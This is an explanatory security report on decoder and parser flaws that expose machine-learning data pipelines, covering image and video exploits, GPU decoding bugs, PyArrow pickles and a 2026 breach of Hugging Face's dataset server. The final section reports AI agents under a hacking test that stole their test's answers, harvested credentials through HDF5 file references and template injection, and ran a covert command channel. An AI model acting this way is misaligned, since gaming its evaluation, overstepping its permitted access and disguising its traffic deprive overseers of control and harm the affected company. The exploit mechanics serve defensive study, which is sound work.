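After a system update, a scan of system packages finds nothing wrong, although four flawed copies may remain, including the Pillow copy that opens the pictures. A scan of Python packages does better, but it compares package names and versions with published advisories and does not inspect a wheel's contents. Its results therefore depend on when someone wrote the advisory. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-175* (2023), the entry for Pillow, came out five days after the repaired version. The GitHub advisory for opencv-python, as it appears in GitLab's *GHSA-qr4w-53vh-m672* (2024), is dated 30 August 2024, eleven months after the fix, so a scanner that relied on it alone could have passed the old OpenCV wheel for most of a year.

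The team's own tool is in neither list. Searching for files with "libwebp" in their names won't find it either, because the compiler has merged the library into a larger program. The team has to keep a record of what it compiled, or search the compiled files for traces of the library.

### An image that carried a whole attack

Beer and Groß (2021) analysed an earlier NSO attack on a Saudi activist, which also began with a file sent to an iPhone and exploited a flaw in an image decoder. Similar attacks on Android have had less public attention. In December 2025, Google Project Zero published a detailed analysis of an attack on Samsung phones through Quram, an image-decoding library made by Quramsoft.

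Between July 2024 and February 2025, six suspicious images appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people upload files to check them for malware. Several had names like those WhatsApp gives to pictures it receives. They had JPEG extensions but were DNG files, a format for unprocessed camera photos. The phone's software tried its ordinary decoder first and, when that failed, passed the file to the DNG decoder. This let the attacker choose the parser, as Pillow's format detection does.

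A DNG file can include a list of instructions for the program that opens it, such as corrections for lens distortion. Each instruction specifies the colour planes it applies to, and an ordinary picture has a red, a green and a blue plane. The malicious file specified plane 5,125. The library miscalculated where the range of planes ended and did not check that the specified plane existed. It went to where plane 5,125 would have been, some 10,000 bytes beyond a one-pixel image, and added a number chosen by the attacker to the value stored there.

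This gave the attackers much more control than the WebP flaw, which lets an attacker write only a few possible values and then stops the decoder, whereas the DNG decoder carried on to the next instruction. The file had more than 25,000 instructions, compared with a handful in an ordinary file, although most of them only arranged the phone's memory. Address randomisation did not help much, because the instructions could copy addresses and do arithmetic on them while the decoder was running. One image therefore contained everything needed to run a program on the phone, including the spyware, which could access all the owner's photos and videos.

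Project Zero called the flaw "quite shallow" and thought fuzzing or manual review could have found it. Samsung fixed it in April 2025 without announcing it and assigned it a CVE number, CVE-2025-21042, only in September. For those five months, anyone who tracked flaws by CVE number would have had no record of it.

The process that opened the images resembles a training pipeline more than a messaging app does. It was a background service that provides AI features and periodically scans the pictures and videos stored on the phone. The owner may have had to tap the image once to download it, since WhatsApp is designed not to download pictures from strangers automatically, and Project Zero found no sign that the attackers could bypass this. A program that collects images from the web needs no such tap, because it downloads everything on its list.

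### From phones to training clusters

Neither attack was aimed at a training cluster, and the files would be unlikely to work on one. In the WebP file that Beer examined, about 1 kilobyte out of 5.5 megabytes triggered the flaw. Nearly all the rest was camera metadata in Apple's own format. Reading it made the phone allocate memory nearly half a million times, which was meant to arrange the memory so that the small overflow hit something useful to the attacker. Pillow on a Linux machine would not normally unpack that metadata. If the file ended up in a web dataset by accident, an unpatched decoder would probably reject it or crash.

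An attacker would have to build a new exploit for the cluster without being able to see it. Beer's experience suggests this is hard. He had the exploit files, test iPhones and tools for sending them modified files, but he still couldn't get the exploit to work, apparently because he had no phone of the exact model and iOS version it was made for. The attackers who targeted Samsung phones supported seven versions of the library with one file and made separate files for two memory allocators. They could do this because a phone maker ships a limited number of software versions and anyone can buy the phones. On a cluster, each team chooses its own software versions, and a worker process may have decoded thousands of other images before it reaches the malicious one, which makes its memory harder to predict.

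An attacker can still learn about a pipeline from the name that img2dataset gives in its requests. Many teams also build on the same public container images, which an attacker can install and practise on.

The attacker can also try many times. Suppose 50 combinations of library and operating system are plausible, and a crafted file works on only one of them and crashes the decoder on the rest. The attacker can plant 50 files, one for each combination. If the cluster opens them in random order, about 24 or 25 will fail before the right one, each killing a worker process. A phone owner might not notice a failed attempt, but two dozen native crashes in a short time are conspicuous. The attacker can hide the pattern by spreading the files across several datasets, but the attack then takes longer. If the exploit also has to guess memory addresses, the number of failures grows quickly. In that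 case, a flaw like Samsung's, which lets the file work out the addresses, is far more dangerous than one like libwebp's.

Attackers can also keep using a flaw after it has been patched. Crash records that Beer received in late 2024 showed that somebody was still sending the WebP exploit to phones in November 2023, two months after the patch. Phones prompt their owners to update, but research teams often keep the same package versions so that they can repeat an experiment exactly. An image planted in a dataset in 2023 will still be there when somebody opens it with a 2023 version of Pillow.

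iPhones decode pictures from messages inside a sandbox called BlastDoor, and in the samples that Beer studied the exploit ran inside it. Hawkes had guessed that the attackers avoided the sandbox, and two of the later crash records do show a route around it. On a cluster that decodes images in an ordinary worker process, an attacker would not have to find one.

Beer's analysis depended on evidence left by failed attacks, including the crash logs. A pipeline that restarts a crashed worker and skips the bad file discards the same kind of evidence, unless it keeps a copy of whatever file was open at the time.

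## The vLLM video flaw of 2026

On 2 February 2026, the developers of vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models and answers requests over a network, disclosed a flaw that let attackers take over a server with a crafted video. Randomised memory addresses are one of the main obstacles to such remote attacks, but an ordinary error message revealed an address the attacker could use. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. It affected every version from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, which fixed it.

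vLLM is an inference server, which means that it runs finished models for users instead of training new ones. But it opened videos with OpenCV and FFmpeg, and so do many programs that prepare video for training.

### From a web link to a decoder

A request to a model that accepts video can contain a video's web address. vLLM downloads the video and passes it to OpenCV, which uses FFmpeg to decode it. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), the OpenCV package bundled its own copy of FFmpeg, from the 5.1 series.

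A video file is a container, such as MOV or MP4, that holds compressed pictures and sound. The file names its codec, the method used to compress the pictures, and FFmpeg picks a matching decoder. As with Pillow, this lets the file's maker choose the decoder. Most web video uses a handful of codecs, but FFmpeg supports many more, including JPEG 2000, an image format that cinemas use for digital films and that few vLLM users needed.

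Anyone who could reach a default vLLM server could send it a video, because vLLM requires no API key unless the operator sets one. Setting a key did not prevent this, because one route processed requests before checking the key.

### An address in an error message

The attack started with a damaged image. Pillow could not identify it and raised an error containing Python's standard description of the object that held the file's bytes. That description includes the object's memory address, and vLLM returned the whole message to the sender.

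An attacker who knows an address in one randomised region of memory can estimate where another begins, because the distance between some of these regions varies much less than their positions do. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, this reduces the number of guesses from 4 billion to about 8.

If a server takes one minute to restart after each wrong guess, four billion guesses would take about 7,600 years and eight would take eight minutes. If each restart also shuffles the addresses, the attacker would have to obtain a new one every time.

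### A large plane in a small buffer

Video formats usually store brightness for every pixel but colour for only one pixel in four, because people are less sensitive to fine detail in colour. A decoder therefore needs one large buffer for the brightness plane and two small ones for the colour planes. A JPEG 2000 file can include a channel definition, which assigns each stored channel to a plane.

The decoder reserved buffers of the usual sizes and then followed the file's list when it wrote the pixels. If the list assigned the brightness channel to a colour plane, the decoder wrote a full-size plane into a quarter-size buffer. For a frame W pixels wide and H pixels high, with one byte per value, the excess is:

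W × H − (W/2 × H/2) = 0.75 × W × H bytes

In a 1920 by 1080 frame, the brightness plane takes 2,073,600 bytes but the colour buffer holds only 518,400, so writing the plane into that buffer puts about 1.56 million bytes in other memory. The attacker had far more control than in the libwebp overflow, because the frame size set the length of the overflow and the picture set its bytes. Those bytes could replace the address of code that the program was about to run. The fix is to compare the size of each plane with the size of the buffer it is going into.

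Sources disagree about which decoder was at fault. OSV's entry names libopenjp2, a separate JPEG 2000 library. Google reported the overflow as CVE-2025-9951, which MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) places in FFmpeg's own JPEG 2000 decoder. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* supports Google's account because it describes the vLLM attack as dependent on CVE-2025-9951. If Google and Red Hat are right, updating only libopenjp2 would not have fixed the overflow.

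### Why the attack needed both flaws

The leak and the overflow were in different programs, and neither was enough to take over a server reliably.

| State of the server | What a sender could do |
|---|---|
| Both flaws present | Run code after about 8 guesses |
| Error messages cleaned, old decoder | Crash the server, or run code with a guess that succeeds about once in 4 billion |
| Raw error messages, repaired decoder | Learn a memory address |

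Fixing the leak or replacing the decoder would have broken the attack chain. Replacing the decoder is better because, if only the leak were fixed, an attacker who found another one could still use the overflow. Some decoder flaws, like Samsung's, can also be exploited without a separate leak.

vLLM's developers also had trouble removing addresses from every error message. They wrote a function to do this and added it to the existing routes on 9 January 2026. Six days later they added routes for programs that use the request format of the AI company Anthropic, and these routes returned the raw error text. The developers made the same mistake in another route in March and in live speech recognition in May. vLLM had a general error handler that used the cleaning function, but the new routes caught their errors before they reached the handler.

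Kai Aizen, a security researcher, reported the gaps, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) lists versions up to 0.23.0 as vulnerable. Aizen rated the leak on its own at 5.3 ("medium"). That rating is fair for a server with a repaired decoder but much too low for a server with the old decoder, which shows a weakness of scoring flaws one at a time. Aizen also suggested passing every outgoing error through a single cleaning step, so that developers cannot forget to clean errors when they add a route.

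The overflow had been public for almost five months when vLLM's developers disclosed the chain. Google's record dates from 9 September 2025 and covers FFmpeg versions before 8.0. A proof of concept already existed when CISA assessed the overflow the next day, according to *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

In January 2026 OpenCV's developers changed their build files to use FFmpeg 8.0.1, but the opencv-python 4.13.0.92 wheels still contained the 5.1 series, apparently because the build machines had reused old images. OSV's entry links three code changes to the vLLM repair. Two clean the error messages, and the entry doesn't describe the third, so an operator who has updated vLLM should still check which FFmpeg version the installed OpenCV contains.

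A team can also remove decoders it doesn't need. Unstructured's *feat*, a code change to a library that prepares documents for AI systems, replaced the standard OpenCV wheels in the library's container images with a build that leaves out FFmpeg. This eliminated 14 known FFmpeg flaws, and the developers confirmed that text recognition still worked on a real document image. A program that reads only documents and photos loses nothing without FFmpeg. But the change covers only the container images, so someone who installs the library another way may still get a wheel that includes FFmpeg.

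### Who was exposed, and whether anyone attacked

This attack could only affect vLLM servers that offered a video model, so text-only servers were safe. The number of vulnerable servers was probably far smaller than the title of OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* suggests, although nobody has published a count. The title omits the video requirement, and OX Security based its warning partly on vLLM's more than 3 million downloads a month. Downloads are a poor measure of servers because automated builds download the same package repeatedly.

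Evidence of real attacks is also lacking. In an assessment included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), CISA recorded no exploitation as of 3 February, one day after disclosure, but judged that attackers could automate the attack. Orca Security, a cloud security company, also found no publicly confirmed exploitation but warned that a detailed technical description was available. Both assessments were made soon after disclosure and cannot rule out later attacks. Operators could check an old server by looking for image errors followed by video requests and crashes.

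Red Hat, which ships vLLM in several AI products, agreed with the 9.8 rating. It had no workaround that met its standards, so its customers had to install the update.

### What changes in a training job

A video loader that uses the same FFmpeg has the same overflow. Hugging Face's loading function needs FFmpeg for video columns, and a loader that reads video through OpenCV's wheels uses the FFmpeg bundled with them. vLLM can also decode with TorchCodec, a video library from the PyTorch project that uses the operating system's FFmpeg. One machine can therefore have two copies of FFmpeg, and a setting determines which one opens an untrusted video.

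The operating system's copy of FFmpeg is not always the safer choice. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) shows that, as of October 2025, FFmpeg was fixed in Ubuntu 24.04, but Ubuntu had decided not to fix it in 22.04, 20.04 and 18.04, calling the "backport too intrusive". Debian's *CVE-2025-9951* also lists FFmpeg 5.1.7 as vulnerable. A team that keeps an old Ubuntu image so its experiments are repeatable can install every available update and still have the flaw.

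Developers also run inference servers such as vLLM inside training clusters. In reinforcement learning, the server quickly generates a model's answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a labelling job, the server runs a model that writes captions for pictures or videos later used as training data. The advisories describe attacks only on servers that take requests from the attacker. A labelling job is the closer match to the published attack because it may pass a stranger's video straight to the decoder on a machine that also holds the captioning model's weights. A reinforcement-learning job that uses only text would not decode video.

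In the attack on vLLM, the attacker sent a bad image, read a memory address in the server's reply, and then made a video to fit that address. A training job doesn't send the attacker a reply. Pillow may raise the same error, including a memory address, but the message goes to a log inside the cluster. The attacker also has to finish the video before the job opens it, perhaps months before the process whose addresses it must fit has started.

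That returns the attacker to guessing. If they plant 40,000 crafted videos and there are 4 billion possibilities, the chance that any of the videos works is about 1 in 100,000, and the job would crash tens of thousands of times. The 9.8 rating is for a server that anyone can query, so it overstates the risk of this chain to a training job.

Some arrangements bring the reply back:

- A website that converts uploaded datasets and shows the uploader why a conversion failed has vLLM's weakness if it prints the raw error.
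- Public logs can expose addresses too. A program that starts its workers by copying itself gives them all the same memory layout, so an address from one worker stays useful against the others until the job restarts.
- An intruder who already controls one machine in a cluster can send requests to a vLLM server on another. If the operators relied on the private network and set no key, both steps of the attack work as published.

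An attacker who only wants to stop a job doesn't need to know a memory address, because the overflow alone can crash a worker. A separate flaw in vLLM's video loader could let a sender exhaust the server's memory without corrupting it. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5497*, the loader accepted any number of JPEG frames in one request. A training loader also needs a frame limit, because a ten-hour recording can have the same extension as a short clip.

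### Flaws in GPU decoding libraries

Pipelines that decode on the GPU can use NVIDIA's nvJPEG for JPEG files, nvJPEG2000 for JPEG 2000, and DALI to prepare batches. NVIDIA disclosed flaws in all three in 2025 and 2026.

| Disclosed | Library | Flaw | Most serious effect listed | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | nvJPEG2000 | Four kinds of write outside a buffer | Code execution | February 2025 update |
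| September 2025 | nvJPEG | Out-of-bounds write in GPU memory | Information disclosure | 13.0 |
| April 2026 | DALI | Unsafe deserialisation | Code execution | 2.0 |
| June 2026 | DALI | Heap overflow and unchecked index | Code execution | 2.1 |

NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) lists four flaws that a crafted JPEG 2000 file could trigger, three of which might lead to code execution. Cisco's Talos group published the details of two. Talos' *NVIDIA nvJPEG2000 cSIZ out-of-bounds write vulnerability* (2025) describes one of them. The header of a JPEG 2000 file gives the number of components, such as colour channels, and the nvJPEG2000 library reserves a record for each. A later part of the file gives settings for one component, identified by number, but the library did not check that this number was within the declared range. In the Talos test, the file declared three components and then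 gave settings for number 64, so the library wrote the settings far past the last record.

This is almost the same mistake as in Samsung's decoder. Talos' *NVIDIA nvJPEG2000 Coding Style Component index out-of-bounds write vulnerability* (2025) describes a similar error in another part of the format, where an unchecked component number let an attacker write arbitrary data. NVIDIA released its patch about four months after Talos reported the flaw.

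The nvJPEG flaws look milder. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23275* (2025) describes how certain image dimensions cause a write outside the intended GPU memory. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23274* (2025) describes an out-of-bounds read while the library encodes an image, which could affect a pipeline that re-encodes images on the GPU. Debian's *CVE-2025-23272* describes a read error that a crafted JPEG can cause during decoding. CVELogic's *nvidia nvjpeg CVE Vulnerabilities* also lists a division by zero and scores the GPU write at only 4.2.

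NVIDIA's description of the GPU write assumes that the attacker already has an account on the machine, which is reasonable for a workstation. In a training pipeline, the picture can come from a stranger without an account, so the score may understate how easily an attacker could reach the flaw, though not the harm it could do afterwards.

The DALI bulletins are harder to act on because they contain little detail. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) for April concerns deserialisation, or rebuilding a program's objects from stored data, which can run an attacker's code if the program doesn't check the data properly. The German technology site heise, in *AI Tools*, attributed the danger to DALI's processing of untrusted data and knew of no attacks.

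Teams that updated to DALI 2.0 in April had to update again two months later. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) for June lists 2.1 as the fixed version. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24180* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the heap overflow, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24181* (2026) describes the unchecked index. Both flaws have a severity score of 7.3. The entries place each flaw in "a component" without naming the file format or function, so a team that uses DALI only for JPEG photos cannot tell whether its files reach the faulty code and has to assume that they do.

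### GPU decoding and isolation

Part of the decoder still runs on the CPU when decoding moves to the GPU. In the Talos test, the faulty write happened in the function that parses the file, which runs on the CPU. Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use main memory, detected the write in the main program's heap. An attacker who exploited the flaw would control a normal process on the machine and have that process's access to files and keys.

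The choice of process matters more with GPU decoding. Decoding in separate workers protects the weights from a faulty decoder, but GPU decoding saves the most time when the pixels stay on the GPU for the model to use. The simplest way to keep them there is to decode inside the training process, which removes that protection. The decoder's buffers may then share the program's GPU memory with the weights and the current batch, so a stray write could alter them without causing a crash. NVIDIA lists only denial of service and information disclosure for the nvJPEG write, and nobody has publicly shown that a crafted picture can change a model this way.

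A GPU decoder is also harder to confine and inspect. Its sandbox must let it communicate with the graphics driver, a large body of privileged native code, and so exposes more to an attacker than a sandbox around a decoder that needs only its input file and some memory. NVIDIA distributes nvJPEG2000 as compiled code, so Talos had to work from the machine instructions. Developers can't rebuild the library without the faulty part, as they can rebuild OpenCV without FFmpeg. During the Talos test, Valgrind also printed a warning that it might report false errors because it did not recognize one of the program's requests to a device driver.

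Re-encoding untrusted files first, as img2dataset does by default, also protects a GPU decoder. A team can do this once, on CPUs in a machine without valuable credentials, and keep most of the speed of GPU decoding. The drawbacks are extra storage and a small loss of image quality.

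## The malicious dataset that breached Hugging Face in July 2026

A parser can expose a machine even when it works as its developers intended. Some data formats have features that open other files or run code, and a program may use those features automatically when it reads an untrusted file. Address randomisation doesn't stop these attacks, because they don't depend on where anything is in memory. Fuzzers usually miss them too, because the program doesn't crash or access memory it shouldn't.

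### Data files that ran code

Pitrou (2023) warned in *CVE-2023-47248* that a malicious Arrow, Feather or Parquet file could run an attacker's code on a machine that read it with PyArrow, the Python version of Apache Arrow. Arrow lets developers define custom column types, such as a type for map coordinates. If a developer defined the type in Python, PyArrow could store the definition in the file as a pickle, which it unpickled when somebody opened the file. Loading a pickle can run code, so an attacker could replace the definition with instructions that ran before the program processed any rows.

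Every PyArrow version from 0.14.0 to 14.0.0 had the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2023-47248* (2023) rates it 9.8 out of 10, the same as the vLLM video flaw. For a training job, the PyArrow rating is much more realistic because the attack needs no memory address and no reply from the machine, so a file planted months earlier can work on the first attempt.

PyArrow 14.0.1 fixed the flaw. According to GitLab's *CVE-2023-47248* (2023), other Arrow implementations were not affected, and libraries that depend on PyArrow should require the repaired version. The upgrade matters to users of Hugging Face's loading function, which stores every dataset as an Arrow table. Arrow's developers offered a small add-on package, pyarrow-hotfix, for teams that could not upgrade, according to NixOS's *PyArrow, PyArrow*.

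Uploaders to Hugging Face's hub used to have a more direct way to run code. They could include a loading script, a Python program that downloaded and parsed the dataset's files. This helped with unusual formats, but everyone who loaded the dataset ran the uploader's program. Later versions of the library ran a script only if the user set an option called trust_remote_code.

The scripts were also a problem for Hugging Face's own servers, which open uploaded datasets to show previews. In the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, Hugging Face explained that it had switched off previews for datasets with scripts because people were abusing them. It recommended uploading the data as CSV or Parquet instead.

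In July 2025 Hugging Face went further and removed support for dataset scripts from the library, starting with version 4.0.0. In the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user reported that a well-known collection of annotated news text would no longer load because it relied on a script. A reply suggested a copy of the dataset that doesn't need one. Datasets that nobody has converted don't load in these versions, which makes old experiments harder to repeat.

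Models on the hub can still include Python code, which Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, runs only if the user agrees. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 downloaded one kind of code file and saved it to disk before checking for consent. The library did not run the file without permission, so the flaw is much less serious than PyArrow's, but it put a stranger's code on users' machines before they could refuse it.

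### Numbers stored outside the file

Removing scripts left only data formats, some of which have powerful features of their own. An HDF5 file normally contains its arrays, but with a feature called external raw storage, it contains only an array's shape and number type and a list of other files that hold the numbers. When a program reads the array, the HDF5 library opens those files and returns their bytes in that shape. A laboratory might use this when an instrument writes terabytes of plain binary output, because a small HDF5 file can then describe the output, which doesn't have to be copied.

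The library cannot check whether the outside file was meant to hold numbers, because every file is a sequence of bytes and a program can treat any byte as a number from 0 to 255. For example, a server might have a text file that begins with "TOKEN=", followed by a secret key. A stranger could upload an HDF5 file that describes an array of 8-bit numbers and gives the text file's path as the location of the data. A program that displays the array will show 84, 79, 75, 69, 78, 61 and then the key as numbers, which the stranger can turn back into text with a standard character table.

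Heber, of The HDF Group, also recommends caution with HDF5's external links, virtual datasets and plugins. An external link leads to an object in another HDF5 file, and a virtual dataset assembles one array from parts of several HDF5 files. Both expose less than external raw storage, because the outside file must itself be an HDF5 file. A plugin is compiled code that the library loads when needed, for example to unpack an unusual kind of compression.

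### From a table preview to the server's secrets

Hugging Face's dataset server produces the site's dataset previews. Its worker programs open uploaded files with a loader that follows a configuration the uploader also supplies, and the service returns the first rows to anyone who requests them. In July 2026 the service processed malicious datasets from a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. The agents were trying to steal the answers to their test.

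On 11 July one agent published a dataset with HDF5 files whose external storage pointed to paths on the processing server. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a worker opened those paths and returned the contents through the interface that serves first rows. One of the paths was /proc/self/environ, where a Linux process can read its own environment variables, the settings it received when it started. Operators often pass passwords and keys to a service in these variables. The path is the same on every Linux machine, so the intruder could use it without knowing how Hugging Face had set up the server.

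According to Hugging Face's summary of the attack, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the intruder also obtained the worker's source code, which an attacker can search for further flaws.

*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, explains that Hugging Face's service checked remote addresses against a list of permitted ones but did not check local paths. A path inside an HDF5 file is especially easy to miss because it isn't visible in the configuration, so software has to parse the file to find it.

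A preview of 100 rows, each with 40 eight-bit numbers, returns only 4,000 bytes. At that rate, copying a 16 MB archive of private test material, which the intruder later copied by other means, would have taken 4,000 previews. But 4,000 bytes can hold dozens of keys, and the worker's environment included a credential for Hugging Face's production systems. Other agents repeated the technique and shared the credential. One used it to obtain more environment data, including a working pair of keys for cloud storage. None of this required the intruder to run a command on a Hugging Face machine.

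### A template that ran commands

The intruder was able to run commands through a different feature of the same loader. fsspec is a Python library that opens files from many kinds of storage in the same way. It can read a reference file, a small index that lists pieces of other files and presents them as one dataset. An index may need the same long web address thousands of times, so its author can define the address once and use a short placeholder everywhere else. fsspec can fill in the placeholders with Jinja2, a template language for Python.

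Jinja2 can evaluate expressions inside a template's placeholders, and in its normal mode these expressions can reach Python's own functions, including those that start other programs. Template injection is an attack in which an outsider supplies text that a program evaluates as a template. Jinja2 has a restricted mode, or sandbox, for untrusted templates, but according to OpenAI, the worker evaluated the expression outside a sandbox. Plain text replacement would have been enough to shorten web addresses.

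One agent confirmed that a reference file could make a worker run a command, and later the same day an agent used such a file to run one. The agents then used the same flaw to install a small control program, which fetched instructions from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results there. This traffic was unlikely to look suspicious, since reading datasets is the worker's job. By the end, the agents had run code on 41 workers.

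OpenAI also lists archives designed to write files wherever the intruder chose, but only as tests. Many dataset loaders unpack ZIP and TAR files automatically, so they have to reject any archive entry whose path leads outside the destination folder.

### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face ran the workers on Kubernetes, software that distributes containers over a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine is a node, and the containers on it run in groups called pods. From a worker's pod, the intruder could collect one credential after another:

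- Cloud providers run a metadata service, an internal address that gives programs on a machine temporary keys for that machine. It let the intruder act as the node, and noze explains that the intruder could then ask Kubernetes for fresh tokens.
- By entering a privileged container, the intruder gained root access to a node, which means full control of the machine.
- With a compromised worker's token, the intruder read the secret of a shared connector, a tool for managing access to clusters. Because of a configuration mistake, the connector's account had administrator rights.
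- Secrets stored in the cluster included a signing key. Anyone who has such a key can issue identity tokens that other services accept, so the intruder no longer needed to steal them.
- A key for the company's private network let the intruder get past the restrictions on Hugging Face's code repositories.

The intruder went from running code in one pod to administrator and host-level access in more than one cluster in under 13 hours. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the whole campaign, of which 7,677 (44%) took place on 11 July. Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts differ on how much access the connector's secret gave. In noze's reading of Hugging Face's timeline, the secret gave administrator rights across several clusters. OpenAI's report lists about 54 clusters and other destinations that the connector advertised, but describes administrator-level access to one of them and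 a pod with access to the host machine in another.

Some limits worked. One agent obtained only a node's temporary credentials, which let it read information about that node and its own pod, but Kubernetes denied its requests for broader lists and for stored secrets.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that exposed service credentials enabled most of what the intruder did after gaining the ability to run code. noze also considers ordinary configuration mistakes more important than the software flaws. Both are right about the spread, because the intruder did not reach a second cluster through a decoder flaw. But the intruder could not reach the workers' credentials until the dataset server opened a hostile file, and a company with many services will usually have a few forgotten configuration mistakes like the connector's.

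Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets that seemed to hold test material and solutions. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private source repository and opened a draft pull request, which was closed without being merged. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its published packages matched their expected fingerprints.

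### Why the published accounts differ

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the breach to "two code-execution paths", which were template injection and what it called a remote-code dataset loader. Two weeks later, Heber wrote for The HDF Group that HDF5 ran no attacker code and that external storage behaved as documented.

The two accounts differ mostly because Hugging Face learned more between the two dates. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, describes an HDF5 file read instead of a remote-code loader and names Jinja2 as the way the intruder ran code. Elastic, a security company, also treats this timeline as a clarification of the first notice. The original wording was misleading because "remote-code dataset loader" sounds like the loading scripts that Hugging Face had removed from its library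 a year earlier.

| Account | Date in 2026 | How the intruder read files | How the intruder ran code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, first notice | 16 July | Not described separately | Remote-code loader and template injection |
| Hugging Face, timeline | 27 July | HDF5 external storage | Jinja2 template injection |
| Heber | 30 July | HDF5 external storage | Jinja2 template injection |
| OpenAI | August | HDF5 external storage, plus a heap over-read | Jinja2 template injection |

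OpenAI's later report supports Heber's main point, that the agent behind the first HDF5 file did not run operating-system commands. The report adds that, on the same day, an agent used a different HDF5 technique to cause a heap over-read, and the worker returned a limited piece of the neighbouring memory. Heber's account does not mention this.

Heber's statements about external storage remain correct, but HDF5's role in the breach went beyond that documented feature. OpenAI doesn't say which code contained the over-read or give a CVE for it, so people who use HDF5 elsewhere cannot easily check whether they have the same bug. They need two separate fixes, because fixing the over-read would not stop external storage from reading other files.

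Hugging Face and OpenAI were both directly involved, and noze pointed out that no outside investigator had confirmed Hugging Face's account. OpenAI's report has since made the basic sequence more credible, because both companies describe an HDF5 file read followed by template injection, despite having different interests and working partly from different records. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings.

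### The repairs and the untrusted-file profile

By the time of its first notice, Hugging Face had closed the paths the intruder used to get in, rebuilt the compromised nodes and begun replacing credentials. It tightened the rules on what its clusters may run. Serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes any day of the week, which matters because the intruder did most of its work on a weekend. noze adds that Hugging Face has blocked pods from reaching the metadata service.

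Heber explains that Hugging Face dealt with the file read by changing how its own software handles external references in HDF5 files. The HDF5 library itself did not change, so any other service that opens strangers' HDF5 files has to make a similar fix.

Heber advises such services to reject external storage unless they need it and to run the reader with as little file system access as possible. A service that inspects files should be able to list their outside references without opening them, because opening a reference to see where it leads does what the attacker wants.

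The HDF Group also sees a need for an untrusted-file profile, a set of rules for files from outside sources. The library would refuse access to external resources by default, and an application could see which resources a file refers to and decide whether to allow them. As of 30 July 2026, this was only a proposal, and Heber gave no release date. He called the breach a key case study for the group's security work, which has funding from the US National Science Foundation. Until a profile exists, developers have to build the same checks into each application.

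### The format or the service

Forkast, a news site, blames Hugging Face's data-loading pipeline, and there is a good case for this. External storage is an old, documented HDF5 feature that scientists have legitimate uses for in files they trust. Hugging Face chose to open strangers' files in a process that held production secrets. The template flaw had nothing to do with HDF5, so the intruder could still have run commands even if the HDF5 library had been perfectly safe.

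Heber takes some responsibility on behalf of the format, writing that "'Working as designed' does not resolve the issue." A developer who calls a function to read an array doesn't expect it to open an unrelated file. The library allows this by default, so every application that uses it inherits the danger.

When each application has to solve this problem alone, a warning about one may not reach users of another. The machine learning library Keras, which can store a model's weights in HDF5, is an example. NVD's *CVE-2026-1669 Detail* describes how a crafted model file could use external datasets to read files on the machine that loaded it. GCVE (2026) dates the record to 11 February, five months before the breach. Google assigned the CVE number to Keras, so a team that checked its software for known flaws would not have been warned about its own HDF5 reader. Users of libwebp had a similar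 problem in 2023, when Google first listed the libwebp flaw as a Chrome flaw.

Keras's repair was also incomplete. It blocked external storage but did not check for virtual datasets, so a crafted file could still read data from other HDF5 files on the machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12480* (2026) published this flaw on 1 July, ten days before an agent uploaded its malicious dataset to Hugging Face. According to Rapid7, versions 3.12.2 and 3.14.1 fix it. The Keras developers were trying to remove this danger and still missed one of the routes by which an HDF5 file can load data from outside itself. That is strong evidence for a safe default in the HDF5 library, where one group of specialists can deal with every such route.

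A safe default would break some existing scientific programs, or at least force their developers to switch the feature back on. That seems worthwhile, because a laboratory can change one setting more easily than every service can discover the danger for itself. Changing the format is the better way to prevent another attack of this kind. But Hugging Face bears more of the responsibility for this breach, because it decided which secrets a program that opened strangers' files could access.

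The severity ratings understate this sort of flaw. In GCVE's record for the first Keras flaw, CISA rated the technical impact as "partial" because the attacker can read files but not control the machine. That rating is reasonable for a person loading a model on a laptop, but on Hugging Face's server, reading one file was enough to expose a production credential.

### No known attack on a training run

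No attacker is publicly known to have compromised a training run through a decoder. The breach of the dataset server is the closest real incident so far. Like the early stages of a training pipeline, the server took files from strangers, chose a loader, parsed the files and passed on the rows. But it did not feed a model in training, so it was not a training pipeline itself, and none of the published accounts reports damage to a training job. The intruder relied mainly on features that worked as designed.

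Only the heap over-read in this breach resembles the memory errors in libwebp or OpenCV. The attacker used it to exploit a live service that processes AI datasets, but it returned only a small amount of memory, and the intruder ran code by another route. The real attacks through image decoders that the Citizen Lab and Google Project Zero studied were on phones. CISA and Orca Security had found no attacks using the vLLM video flaw when they assessed it.

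The lack of known cases is weak evidence that training pipelines are safe. Companies may not publish their incidents, and a training job that skips a bad file and restarts may leave little to investigate. Even Hugging Face, which had several security tools running, did not connect the tools' warnings quickly enough during the attack. The intruder also disguised its traffic. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and that investigators had to reproduce the intruder's encoding to find the rest.

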